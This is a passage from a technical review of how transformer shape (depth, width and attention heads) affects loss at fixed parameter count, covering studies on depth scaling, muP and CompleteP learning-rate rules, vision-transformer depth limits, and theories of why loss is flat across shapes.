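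There is even less evidence from images. *DuoFormer* (2025), which studies a medical imaging model, varies the number of heads from 4 to 12 at a fixed width of 768 and finds that 8 work best on both of its datasets. Because it tests only one width, it can't show how the best number changes as models grow. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) pads images to make the sequence longer and reports that a small vision transformer with a single head of dimension 16 falls from 47.8% accuracy at 65 tokens to 40.0% at 1,025. This is a reason to give models more attention capacity for longer sequences, but it doesn't show whether to add heads or widen them. The InternVL team found little difference between head dimensions of 64 and 128 at 6 billion parameters.

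The case for including heads in joint scaling is therefore weak. A proper test would vary the number of heads at fixed N, repeat this at several widths with enough images to avoid overfitting, and check whether the best head dimension stays constant or grows with width.

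## Later tests of depth against width in language models

Researchers have compared depth with width far more often than they have varied the number of heads, mostly in language models. Their results bear on premise 2 of the argument for N, that shape changes the loss only a little at fixed N, and on premise 5, that pretraining loss is a good proxy for the performance one wants.

### Images and text have different best ratios

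Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found an early sign that the best shape depends on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, they trained transformers to predict images, videos and answers to mathematical problems one token at a time. In many of the image models, every colour value of every pixel was a token, so a 32 × 32 image became 3,072 tokens. They held N fixed, varied the ratio of width to depth, and trained the models close to convergence. The best ratio was about 5 for both images and mathematics, compared with about 100 for text.

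With ViT-B's 85 million block parameters, a width-to-depth ratio of 100 gives about 9 standard blocks of width 890, while a ratio of 5 gives about 66 blocks of width 330. ViT-B itself has 12 blocks of width 768, so it is much closer to the best shape for text.

The image models had unusually small blocks, with an MLP width of d instead of 4d and a combined head dimension of d/4 instead of d. Such a block has 3d² weights instead of 12d². A standard block with that many weights would be half as wide, so correcting for this would widen the gap between the best width-to-depth ratios for images and text. The mathematics models in this test had standard blocks and still did best at a ratio of about 5.

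A ratio of 5 may not suit a vision transformer, because generating an image pixel by pixel is a different task from recognising what it shows. But the result means that a range of shapes that works well for text may not work well for images.

### Pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning

*Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) tested premise 5 with more than 200 transformers of 5 million to 30 billion parameters. The models used T5, a Google design with an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the answer. They were pretrained on web text for about 524,000 steps, then fine-tuned on 17 language tasks, including SQuAD and the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections.

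Pretraining loss depended strongly on size and only weakly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, the strong link with size largely disappeared. Tay and colleagues recommend adding layers before enlarging anything else, a strategy they call DeepNarrow. The table compares standard T5 models with deeper alternatives. The score is an average over GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and the parameter counts include embeddings:

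| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 223M | 1.752 | 79.16 |
| Small with 24 layers | 193M | 1.783 | 79.92 |
| Large | 738M | 1.605 | 82.87 |
| Base with 36 layers | 621M | 1.626 | 82.89 |
| XL | 2.9B | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| Large with 36 layers | 1.1B | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XXL | 11.3B | 1.430 | 85.20 |
| XL with 32 layers | 3.8B | 1.500 | 85.42 |

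In each pair, the deeper model has fewer parameters and a higher pretraining loss than the standard model but scores at least as well. However, the scores in each pair differ by less than one point. The gap is larger for a 12-layer version of XXL, which had a lower pretraining loss than the 32-layer XL but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE, against 79.9 for XL. On twelve further tasks, the 24-layer Small beat Base on seven, tied on four and lost on one, and its largest gain was 0.9 points.

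The larger T5 models are a poor test of depth against width. Large, XL and XXL all have tokens of width 1,024. XXL gets its extra parameters from more heads and an MLP 64 times as wide as the tokens, so its poor performance may reflect an oversized MLP. Small and Base are easier to compare because both have MLPs four times as wide as the tokens. Tay and colleagues also found that adding depth stopped improving efficiency at 32 to 36 layers.

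The paper's best-known claim is that a deeper model, a 16-layer Small, can match Base with 50% fewer parameters while training 40% faster. But in the full results, that model has 40% fewer parameters than Base and scores 0.4 points lower.

Tay and colleagues also tried their strategy on vision transformers. They followed the recipe of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with JFT-300M images and 32-pixel patches. ViT-B reached 58.9% in a ten-shot ImageNet test, and a narrower model with 28 layers reached 61.6%. The narrower model's parameter count implies a width of 512. At that width, its blocks have about 88 million weights to ViT-B's 85 million, and it needs 3% more compute per image.

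The 2.7-point gain therefore comes almost entirely from shape. It is more than four times the 0.6 points that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gained from shape at 150 million parameters, and it counts against premise 2 for images. It also agrees with the original ablation, which favoured depth. But it is only one comparison on one test, with only 49 patches per image.

Pretraining loss can also be a poor guide to performance on later tasks when it is close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators to classify small ImageNet images. Classification kept improving as a power law in N even after the generators' pretraining loss had almost stopped falling. Two model shapes with nearly the same pretraining loss could therefore differ more on a later task.

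### How fast depth should grow with size

Finding the best shape at one size does not tell a designer how to enlarge the model. Later studies give growth rules in different terms, but all of them convert to the form depth ∝ N^x. Because N is proportional to ℓd², it is also proportional to ℓ³(d/ℓ)². If the best aspect ratio d/ℓ grows as N^r, then

x = (1 − 2r)/3.

A constant aspect ratio, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended for text, has r = 0 and so gives x = 1/3.

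Fahim and Karim argue in *The Depth Delusion* that designers make language models too deep. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. N then grows as C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34), or C^0.80, so x = 0.12/0.80 = 0.15.

Their main evidence is a pair of models with close to 7 billion parameters each. One has 32 layers of width 4,096 and a loss of 2.298 nats. The other has 64 layers of width 2,816 and a loss of 2.417, which is 0.12 nats worse. The deeper model has 7% fewer parameters, but on Kaplan and colleagues' curve that difference would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

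Fahim and Karim derive the exponents by minimising a formula for the loss at fixed compute, not by a fit to the 30 models. In this step they set the formula's penalty for excess depth to zero, and the rest of the formula depends on depth and width only through ℓd². It therefore gives the same loss for every shape of the same size and cannot determine how depth should grow. Their final printed expression also gives about C^0.28 for both depth and width, not C^0.12 and C^0.34.

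Their measured losses support a more moderate conclusion:

| Size | Layers | Width | Loss | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 | 0.9% |
| 1B | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 | – |
| 1B | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 | 0.6% |
| 1B | 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 | 2.7% |
| 1B | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 | 5.6% |
| 3B | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 | 1.3% |
| 3B | 24 | 3,072 | 2.534 | 0.6% |
| 3B | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 | – |
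| 3B | 56 | 2,176 | 2.585 | 2.6% |
| 3B | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 | 6.4% |

At 1 billion parameters, a fourfold range of depth changes the loss by less than 1%, which fits premise 2. Only the deepest models are clearly worse. Fahim and Karim also advise never using more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. This would limit a model of width 2,432 to 19 layers, but the best 3-billion-parameter model has that width and 40 layers.

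They used one peak learning rate and one random seed for all 30 models. If that learning rate suited deep models badly, it could explain part of the steep rise beyond 48 layers. Some of their smaller differences may be noise. At width 512, a 24-layer model had a loss 0.033 nats higher than a 16-layer one, which they treat as direct evidence that extra layers do harm. But a 32-layer model came within 0.006 nats of the 16-layer one, and 0.033 nats is comparable to the variation Kaplan and colleagues found between repeated runs.

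Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found that depth should grow much faster. They trained 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, to predict web text one byte at a time. They adjusted the MLP width so that shapes of the same nominal size matched within 0.5%. The best depth they tested was 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. To all 152 results they fitted a curve in which the loss rises on either side of a best depth, and that depth follows

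ℓ = 5.3 × (N/10⁶)^0.46.

Width then grows as about N^0.27. At 7 billion parameters, the formula would give roughly 300 layers. Sun and colleagues do not recommend this. They say they did not match compute or depth-specific tuning, and they do not claim a rule for large-scale training.

The exponent is uncertain even within the tested range. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the best tested depth rises only as N^0.37. When Sun and colleagues predicted losses at a size left out of the fit, including depth in the formula reduced the typical error only modestly, from 0.084 to 0.070. All the attention heads had a dimension of 4, compared with 64 in ViT-B, and such narrow heads may have made extra layers unusually valuable.

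*How to scale your HEP ML models*, a particle-physics study, is at the other extreme. Its transformers identify the kind of particle that produced a jet, which is a spray of particles from a collision. The study compared shapes at about 10, 30, 50 and 100 million parameters. The best aspect ratio grew roughly as the square root of N, so r = 1/2 and x = 0, which means all the growth should go into width. A jet contains only about 43 particles on average, and such short inputs may need fewer layers than text does.

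### Why the estimates disagree

The table puts the results side by side. Its last column shows how many layers each rule would give a 24-layer model after a hundredfold increase in N:

| Source | Data | Basis of the estimate | x | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | Particle jets | Best ratio at four sizes | 0 | 24 |
| Fahim and Karim | Text | Derived from a formula | 0.15 | 48 |
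| Kaplan and colleagues | Text | Constant ratio | 0.33 | 111 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Images | Fit to ten-shot error | 0.38 | 138 |
| Sun and colleagues | Text, as bytes | Fit to 152 shapes | 0.46 | 200 |

Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the physics models and those of Sun and colleagues overlap between 10 and 50 million parameters but have the two most extreme exponents. Their data also differ greatly, and Henighan and colleagues had already shown that the best width-to-depth ratio depends on the data.

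Another likely cause is that the loss is nearly flat around the best depth, which also explains the conflicting readings of Kaplan and colleagues' best ratio. Random variation can easily make the best depth look twice or half as large as it is. The physics study covers a tenfold range of sizes, so an error of a factor of two at one end changes x by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, which is about the difference between 0.15 and 0.46. The models of Sun and colleagues cover a range of about 170-fold, so the same error would change their x by about 0.14.

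The studies also differ in how carefully they tuned each shape. The physicists trained every shape at its own predicted best learning rate and batch size, which makes their comparison the fairest of the three new ones, although it covers the narrowest range of sizes. Sun and colleagues tested many more shapes but did not tune them separately for depth. Fahim and Karim's exponent deserves the least weight, because their data did not determine it and they used one learning rate throughout. Rules that adjust training settings for depth can change such comparisons considerably.

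Even with the same models, the result can depend on which runs are included in the fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 language models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072, and depths from 3 to 80 layers. These shapes vary much more than those in earlier scaling studies, most of which kept close to one width-to-depth ratio. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, with a learning rate adjusted to its size.

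They then estimated how the best model size grows with compute, using two methods from the Chinchilla study. One method fits a line through the best models at different levels of compute. Because many of their shapes were never the best at any level, McLeish and colleagues used only the points on the lower convex hull of the loss curves, the tightest convex boundary beneath them. The other method fits the Chinchilla formula for loss to all the runs. The table gives the resulting exponents of compute, with embeddings counted:

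| Runs in the fit | Best models | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Repeated at half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If compute grows tenfold, the lowest exponent implies a model 2.9 times as large and the highest implies one 6.3 times as large. McLeish and colleagues also refitted the Chinchilla study's data using only five of its models, and the exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

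These exponents describe total size rather than depth, but if a fit to thousands of checkpoints can vary this much, an exponent for depth fitted to a few shapes at each size is unlikely to be more reliable. Training length also matters, since the largest change came from leaving out the first 120 billion tokens.

### How layers connect

Comparing shapes at a single model size avoids the problem of fitting an exponent. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven shapes with about 400 million parameters, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640, training them on 8 billion tokens and trying several learning rates for each shape. This is a better-controlled test of premise 2 than Fahim and Karim's larger comparisons.

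They repeated it with ten ways of connecting the layers. Besides the standard design, these include *hyper-connections*, which keep several parallel streams of information instead of one and mix them between layers. *Full attention residuals* let each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, with trained weights that depend on the input. The validation losses were:

| Layers | Width | Standard | Hyper-connections | Full attention residuals |
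|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 2.759 | 2.729 | 2.751 |
| 32 | 896 | 2.782 | 2.699 | 2.718 |

Doubling the depth made the standard model 0.8% worse, even though its smaller embeddings left room for 9% more parameters in its blocks. The other two designs improved by just over 1% and continued to improve up to 70 layers. Holding the block parameters fixed at 300 million gave the same pattern. At 1.6 billion parameters, greater depth still helped models with attention residuals but no longer gave a clear gain with hyper-connections. Wang and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately at that size.

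The best depth therefore depends on how the layers connect, as well as on N and the data. In the standard model, many later layers are nearly interchangeable. When Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of later layers in a 32-layer model, only 8% of the swaps changed the loss by more than 15%. That share was 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with attention residuals.

The experiment is also relevant to premise 5. The deeper models with the two newer designs were generally better at predicting the correct answers to mathematics and science questions, so pretraining loss mostly tracked performance on these tasks. But this test is weaker than Tay and colleagues' because it measures the probability that a model gives to a known answer and involves no fine-tuning.

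McLeish and colleagues also found that, among models of up to 2 billion parameters trained with equal compute, deeper ones had lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks. They cite Google's Gemma team, which reported that a deeper 9-billion-parameter model consistently beat a wider one but published few details.

### Training time and memory

McLeish and colleagues found an advantage for depth when they counted operations, but the deeper models took significantly longer to train with common open-source software for dividing the work among GPUs. This is probably because chips can split a wide matrix between them, while layers must run one after another, which may also have favoured a wide ViT-22B. In the vision experiment of Tay and colleagues, the 28-layer model needed only 3% more operations than ViT-B but completed 20% fewer training steps per second.

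Deep models also need more memory and compute to process long inputs. The compute needed to compare tokens with one another grows with ℓd, as does the memory for stored keys and values. If ℓd² stays fixed, ℓd grows as the square root of depth. Wang and colleagues found that going from 16 to 70 layers in their 400-million-parameter models raised the compute for a 4,096-token text from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory for keys and values.

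According to *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the Chinchilla team chose shallower models than one theory recommended because they ran faster on its hardware. Fahim and Karim suggest that engineering has also pushed designers toward deeper models, since placing successive layers on different machines is simpler than splitting very wide matrices. Dividing a model by layer can keep many machines busy when they process several batches in turn, but a deep model is still slow to answer a single request.

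## Whether deep and wide models were tuned equally well

Comparing shapes at a fixed size is fair only if researchers trained each shape about equally well, which is premise 3 of the argument for N. The settings that matter most are the learning rate and the initialization (the spread of the random starting weights). The best values of both change with width and depth, so using the same settings for every shape favours shapes similar to the one they were tuned on.

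### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Each output of a layer is a sum of d products of a weight and an input. At the start of training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √d. The usual initialization compensates by giving the weights a variance of 1/d.

Training updates cancel much less, because the algorithm computes them from the inputs. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η each step, so the output of a layer of width d changes by about ηd. If an engineer tunes η at width 256 and reuses it at width 4,096, each step changes the outputs about 16 times as much.

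*Tensor Programs V* corrects for this with a set of rules called the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. For Adam, the rules are:

- The matrices inside the blocks keep their usual initial variance of 1/d, but their learning rate falls as 1/d.
- The output matrix also has a learning rate that falls as 1/d, and its initial variance falls as 1/d².
- The input weights and the biases keep the same learning rate at every width.
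- Attention scores are divided by the head dimension k instead of √k, because queries and keys become correlated during training and their dot product then grows in proportion to k.

With these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow transformer was close to the best for a wide one. The researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model, copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter one, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% of the compute used for pretraining.

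Wide models without μP did worse than μP models of the same width even after the researchers tuned the learning rate, because one rate cannot suit every layer. Tuning the learning rate separately for each shape therefore makes comparisons between deep and wide models fairer, but not completely fair.

μP does not correct for depth. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate carries over across widths in a simple linear network, but in its experiments the best rate still seems to fall as the network gets deeper. This makes it hard to say which shapes Kaplan and colleagues favoured when they set the learning rate from N alone. At equal N, the wider model needs a lower rate because of its width and the deeper one because of its depth, so the two errors partly cancel.

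### Scaling each block's output by depth

The extensions of μP to depth multiply what each block adds to a token by a factor that shrinks as the network gets deeper. If x_i is the token entering block i and F_i(x_i) is what the block would normally add, then

x_(i+1) = x_i + ℓ^(−α) F_i(x_i).

In papers on this subject, N usually stands for width and L for depth. In this report, width is still d, depth is ℓ and N is the non-embedding parameter count.

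An ordinary transformer has α = 0. To see what the exponent does, suppose that F_i(x_i) has half the variance of x_i and is uncorrelated with it. Each block then multiplies the variance by 1 + ½ℓ^(−2α), following a calculation by Dey and colleagues for a simplified network:

| α | Factor, 4 layers | Factor, 64 layers | Total growth in variance, 4 layers | Total growth in variance, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
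| 0 | 1 | 1 | ×5.1 | ×190 billion |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 | ×1.60 | ×1.65 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/64 | ×1.13 | ×1.01 |

With α below 0.5, the variance grows without limit as layers are added. Real transformers avoid the explosion in the first row because they normalise the input to each part of a block. Their variance grows only roughly in proportion to depth, but each later block contributes a smaller share of the total.

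The right learning rate η depends on the factor ℓ^(−α). Updates in different blocks tend to push the token in similar directions, so their combined effect is proportional to ℓ × ℓ^(−α) × η. To keep that effect constant as depth changes, η must scale as ℓ^(α−1). Going from 4 layers to 64 therefore means dividing the learning rate by 4 if α = 0.5 and keeping it unchanged if α = 1.

Both values keep training stable, but Dey and colleagues argue that only α = 1 lets a deep network learn in the same way as a shallow one. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. Updating both changes the block's output through terms that contain only one of the updates and a term that contains their product. The size of the product term relative to the others scales as ℓ^(α−1). With α = 0.5, it shrinks from 1/2 at 4 layers to 1/8 at 64, so the deep network behaves more like a linear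 approximation of itself, and settings that suited the shallow network no longer suit the deep one. With α = 1, the relative size doesn't change with depth.

This also helps explain an earlier disagreement. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) found a rule that carried settings across depth when each block had one layer, and so had no product term to lose, but it reported fundamental limitations for blocks with more layers, such as those of transformers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested both kinds of rule on GPT-2-style models and found that the best learning rate stayed the same under the rule for multi-layer blocks but drifted upwards under the rule for single-layer blocks.

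### CompleteP and the penalty for depth

Dey and colleagues call the rule with α = 1 *CompleteP*. They first trained language models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initialization stayed the same across depths with CompleteP, but shifted with standard settings, with μP and with α = 0.5.

They then compared shapes at three sizes, training each model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal amount according to the Chinchilla study:

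| Non-embedding parameters | Shapes | Layers | Aspect ratios | Best shape | Its aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 10 | 2 to 63 | 4 to 704 | 16 layers of width 512 | 32 |
| 300M | 8 | 3 to 125 | 4 to 960 | 24 layers of width 1,024 | 43 |
| 1.5B | 7 | 6 to 179 | 5 to 757 | 32 layers of width 1,984 | 62 |

The best shape was the same with μP and CompleteP. The best depth doubled as N grew 30-fold, so it scaled as about N^0.20, but this exponent is rough because it comes from only three sizes and a coarse set of shapes.

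CompleteP did change how much worse the deep models were. These are the results at 1.5 billion parameters, where the benchmark score is an average over six language tasks:

| Rule | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Difference | Benchmark score, 32 layers | Benchmark score, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 0.091 | 54.3 | 50.1 |
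| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 | 55.2 | 54.3 |

Nearly half of the deep model's disadvantage under μP therefore came from its training settings. This is also why CompleteP saved 34.4% of compute relative to μP at 179 layers, but only 11.8% at 32 layers. With CompleteP, models with aspect ratios as low as 11.8 (about 96 layers at this size) came within 1% of the best loss, while with μP the limit was 38.7 (about 44 layers).

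Dey and colleagues chose the learning rate on a 2-layer model, where all the depth rules coincide. The μP results for 179 layers therefore come from settings reused from a shallow model, and μP might have done better with a new search at that depth. CompleteP also did better in longer training. With 200 tokens per parameter, a 125-layer model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 2.497 with CompleteP and 2.537 with μP.

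The models did not all receive the same compute. They were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so wide models, which have larger embeddings, saw more text. At 50 million parameters, the widest model used over three times as much compute as the deepest. Dey and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each model's loss with a curve fitted to the best model at each size. That curve was fitted to only three points, so the comparison is most reliable at 1.5 billion parameters, where compute varied by less than 20%.

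Other researchers have since applied the same 1/ℓ factor more widely. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found it effective for several training algorithms in models with 3 to 192 layers. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) proves that, with this factor and at fixed width, two measures of how sharply the loss can change do not depend on depth.

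The factor may not be needed with every algorithm, though. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) uses an algorithm that controls the size of each layer's update, and the best learning rate stayed at about 0.25 regardless of how the researchers scaled the blocks.

A rule that lets models of every shape train well also does not determine which shape to choose. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, point out that engineers using such rules often increase width and depth in proportion, but that existing theory cannot show that this is the best use of compute.

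### The apparent depth limit of early vision transformers

In 2021, two groups found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet stopped improving at around 20 layers. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, started from DeiT-Small, which has 12 layers, and added more without changing the width. They trained these models in three ways. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent:

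| Layers | Original recipe | Adjusted drop rate | LayerScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| 18 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| 24 | 78.9 (training failed) | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| 36 | 78.9 (training failed) | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The drop rate is how often training randomly skips a block's contribution, which helps prevent overfitting. Raising it from 5% to 25% made the 36-layer model better than the 18-layer one. At 48 layers, accuracy fell again to 80.7%.

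*LayerScale*, which Touvron and colleagues used in their CaiT models, multiplies each entry of a block's output by its own weight. These weights start at 0.1 in networks of up to 18 layers and at one millionth in the deepest ones, so at first each block changes its input very little. LayerScale resembles the ℓ^(−α) factor, except that training adjusts the weights.

In *DeepViT*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) attributed the limit to attention. In their 32-layer model, more than 90% of the attention patterns after block 17 were similar to one another, and making the last 15 blocks share one set of patterns did not reduce accuracy. They added *re-attention*, a small trained matrix that mixes the patterns of different heads. This raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.9% at 32 layers, but by only 0.2 points at 16 layers.

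Zhou and colleagues tuned their training settings on the base model and reused them at every depth. Since Touvron and colleagues got past 24 layers by changing only the drop rate, the depth limit in DeepViT may also have been partly due to its training settings.

The DeepViT results also show how a training problem can change a comparison of shapes. An ordinary model with 12 layers of width 768 and 86 million parameters scored 79.3%, the same as the ordinary model with 32 layers of width 384 and 48 million parameters. With re-attention, the deeper model scored 1.6 points higher than the ordinary wide one. Zhou and colleagues did not report the wide model with re-attention, but the small gain at 16 layers suggests that it would have gained less than 1.6 points.

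### Attention scores in ViT-22B

Very wide models can fail too. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues found that training failed as they scaled up towards ViT-22B, and they fixed this by normalising the queries and keys, which limits the attention scores. A normalised vector with k entries has a norm of about √k, so the dot product of two such vectors is at most about k, and dividing by √k leaves at most about √k. For ViT-22B, whose head dimension is 128, the limit is about 11, ignoring any trained scale factors. Scores had exceeded 50,000 before the change.

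If Dehghani and colleagues had compared shapes at this size without normalization, the results would mostly have shown which shapes failed to train. A lower learning rate might have let some of those shapes train, but it would also have slowed the others.

### Tests of depth rules on images

Recent experiments confirm that the best learning rate of a vision transformer falls with depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a best rate proportional to depth to the power −3/2. For vision transformers of fixed width, the measured exponents were −1.44 and −1.37 on two small-image datasets and −1.18 on part of ImageNet. Making a model four times as deep therefore lowered its best rate by a factor of 5 to 7.

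The best learning rate at one depth, reused unchanged at other depths, was typically wrong by a factor of about 2. Adjusting it with the −3/2 rule reduced the typical error to about 14%. These are the best rates for a single pass over the data, mostly with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. In convolutional networks, switching to Adam made the exponent 10% to 12% smaller.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, tested how well μP carries settings over to deeper vision models. They chose a learning rate on a 12-layer vision transformer of width 128 trained on small images, then used μP to adapt it to ImageNet models. Two of these were Swin models, which limit attention to local windows and merge tokens in stages:

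| Model | μP, settings from the small model | Tuned separately |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| ViT-B | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Swin-T | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Swin-B | 79.9 | 82.5 |

μP worked well for ViT-B, which is six times as wide as the small model and has the same depth. It did badly for Swin-B, which has 18 blocks in one of its stages alone. With the transferred settings, Swin-B appeared only 0.5 points better than the much smaller Swin-T, but with separate tuning it was 2.1 points better. Each figure comes from a single run, and the change of dataset may also have hurt the transfer.

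Neither study tests CompleteP on plain vision transformers that are the same size but different shapes. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2023 study transferred settings across both the width and depth of vision transformers with α = 0.5. The advantage of α = 1 in language models may therefore not apply fully to images.

### How poor tuning distorts a comparison

The measured difference between two shapes combines the true difference with any difference in how much poor settings hurt each one. If the shapes are equally good, the better-tuned one looks better. If the better shape is also the worse tuned, its advantage can disappear, as in DeepViT, or reverse.

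For language models, however, the best evidence suggests that poor tuning made shape look more important than it is. CompleteP halved the penalty for very deep models without changing which shape was best, which supports premise 2. Fahim and Karim used only one learning rate, so the steep penalty they measured for depth is probably too large. Dey and colleagues also argue that the learning-rate rule in *Gemstones* hurt the performance of its deeper models. If so, *Gemstones* may underestimate the advantage of depth at equal compute.

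The direction of the bias is less clear for images. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0008 for widths from 608 to 1,968, while μP would give the narrowest model a rate 3.2 times that of the widest. If 0.0008 suited the widest models, the narrow ones trained too slowly and the search overestimated the value of width. If 0.0008 suited the narrow models, the search underestimated the value of width.

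Tay and colleagues' result for depth is easier to interpret. Their 28-layer vision transformer beat ViT-B by 2.7 points even though its training recipe was designed for the standard shapes, so poor tuning is more likely to have reduced its lead than to have created it.

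## Why loss can be nearly flat across shapes

Even well-tuned language models have a best shape, but their loss changes little across a wide range of shapes around it. Kaplan and colleagues' argument that non-embedding parameter count (N) governs performance depends on this flatness. They had no theory to explain it, but later researchers have proposed several.

### Deep networks as ensembles

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a deep transformer might behave like an *ensemble*, a group of shallower models that work in parallel and pool their outputs. They took the idea from research on residual networks, convolutional networks whose blocks add their output to their input, as a transformer's blocks do. The final vector is the original input plus every block's contribution. If each contribution depends only weakly on the earlier ones, the blocks work almost in parallel, and their exact number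 matters less. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this idea, and it does not by itself explain why there is a best ratio of width to depth.

### A depth threshold set by width

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that the apparent flatness obscures two different regimes. They used *separation rank* to measure a network's ability to relate different parts of its input. If the input tokens are divided into two halves, A and B, the separation rank is the smallest number of products g(A) × h(B) that sum to the network's output. A network with a separation rank of one cannot relate the two halves to each other.

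They analysed a simplified transformer without softmax, normalisation or the MLP's nonlinear function, and found a threshold at a depth of log₃ d:

- Below the threshold, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ but only slowly with width. A shallower network would need an enormous width to match a deeper one.
- Above it, the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to dℓ, so depth loses its special advantage.

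They then trained ordinary language models with 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters. For each depth, they estimated the width at which the next deeper model begins to do better at equal size. The results fit

ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ.

The width grows exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, but far more slowly. Under the theoretical threshold, log₃ d, each extra layer needs three times the width, while under the fit it needs only 6% more. At a width of 768, the theoretical threshold is 6 layers and the fitted one is 29.

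The experiments also showed that small models could be too deep, which the theory had not predicted. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the fitted curve as the best depth for each size. The curve gives 23 layers of width 555 for 85 million non-embedding parameters, as in ViT-B, and 80 layers of width 13,500 for a language model the size of GPT-3. The best ratio of width to depth rises from 24 to 169, so this account does not support a constant ratio.

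### One term for width and one for depth

A newer account gives an explicit formula for the flatness. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT write the loss of a language model as

L = c_w/d + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀,

where D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the floor. The third term is the loss due to incomplete training. The coefficients c_w, c_ℓ and c_D depend on the data and the architecture, but Liu and Gore argue that the exponents do not.

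The width term comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens with vectors of at most a few thousand entries. It cannot make all the tokens' directions perpendicular, so they overlap and interfere, which is called *superposition*. Two random unit vectors of width d have an average squared overlap of 1/d. If the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along one of them, the overlap is a single entry of the second vector. That vector's d squared entries sum to one, so each averages 1/d. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width halves the loss.

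In a toy network that compressed thousands of features into a much smaller number of dimensions, d, the loss fell as about 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as all the features shared the space. When the network kept only the most frequent features, the exponent depended on how common each feature was. In four families of public language models, the size-dependent part of the loss fell as d^(−0.91), but these models also get deeper as they get wider, so that exponent does not isolate the effect of width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the measurements concern the output matrix and do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

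In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) returned to the ensemble idea for the depth term. They measured how far each layer turns a token's vector in Pythia, a family of public language models. In the 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by almost a right angle. The middle layers each turned it by a similar, small amount for 99.6% of tokens, and these turns were smaller in deeper models. Successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that the layers were not taking small steps along a smooth path.

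If each of the ℓ layers instead makes its own noisy estimate and the network averages them, the error falls as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ. In toy networks, the loss fell as 1/ℓ with noisy targets and as 1/ℓ³ with smooth ones after enough training. A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla study gave exponents of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.98 ± 0.08 for width.

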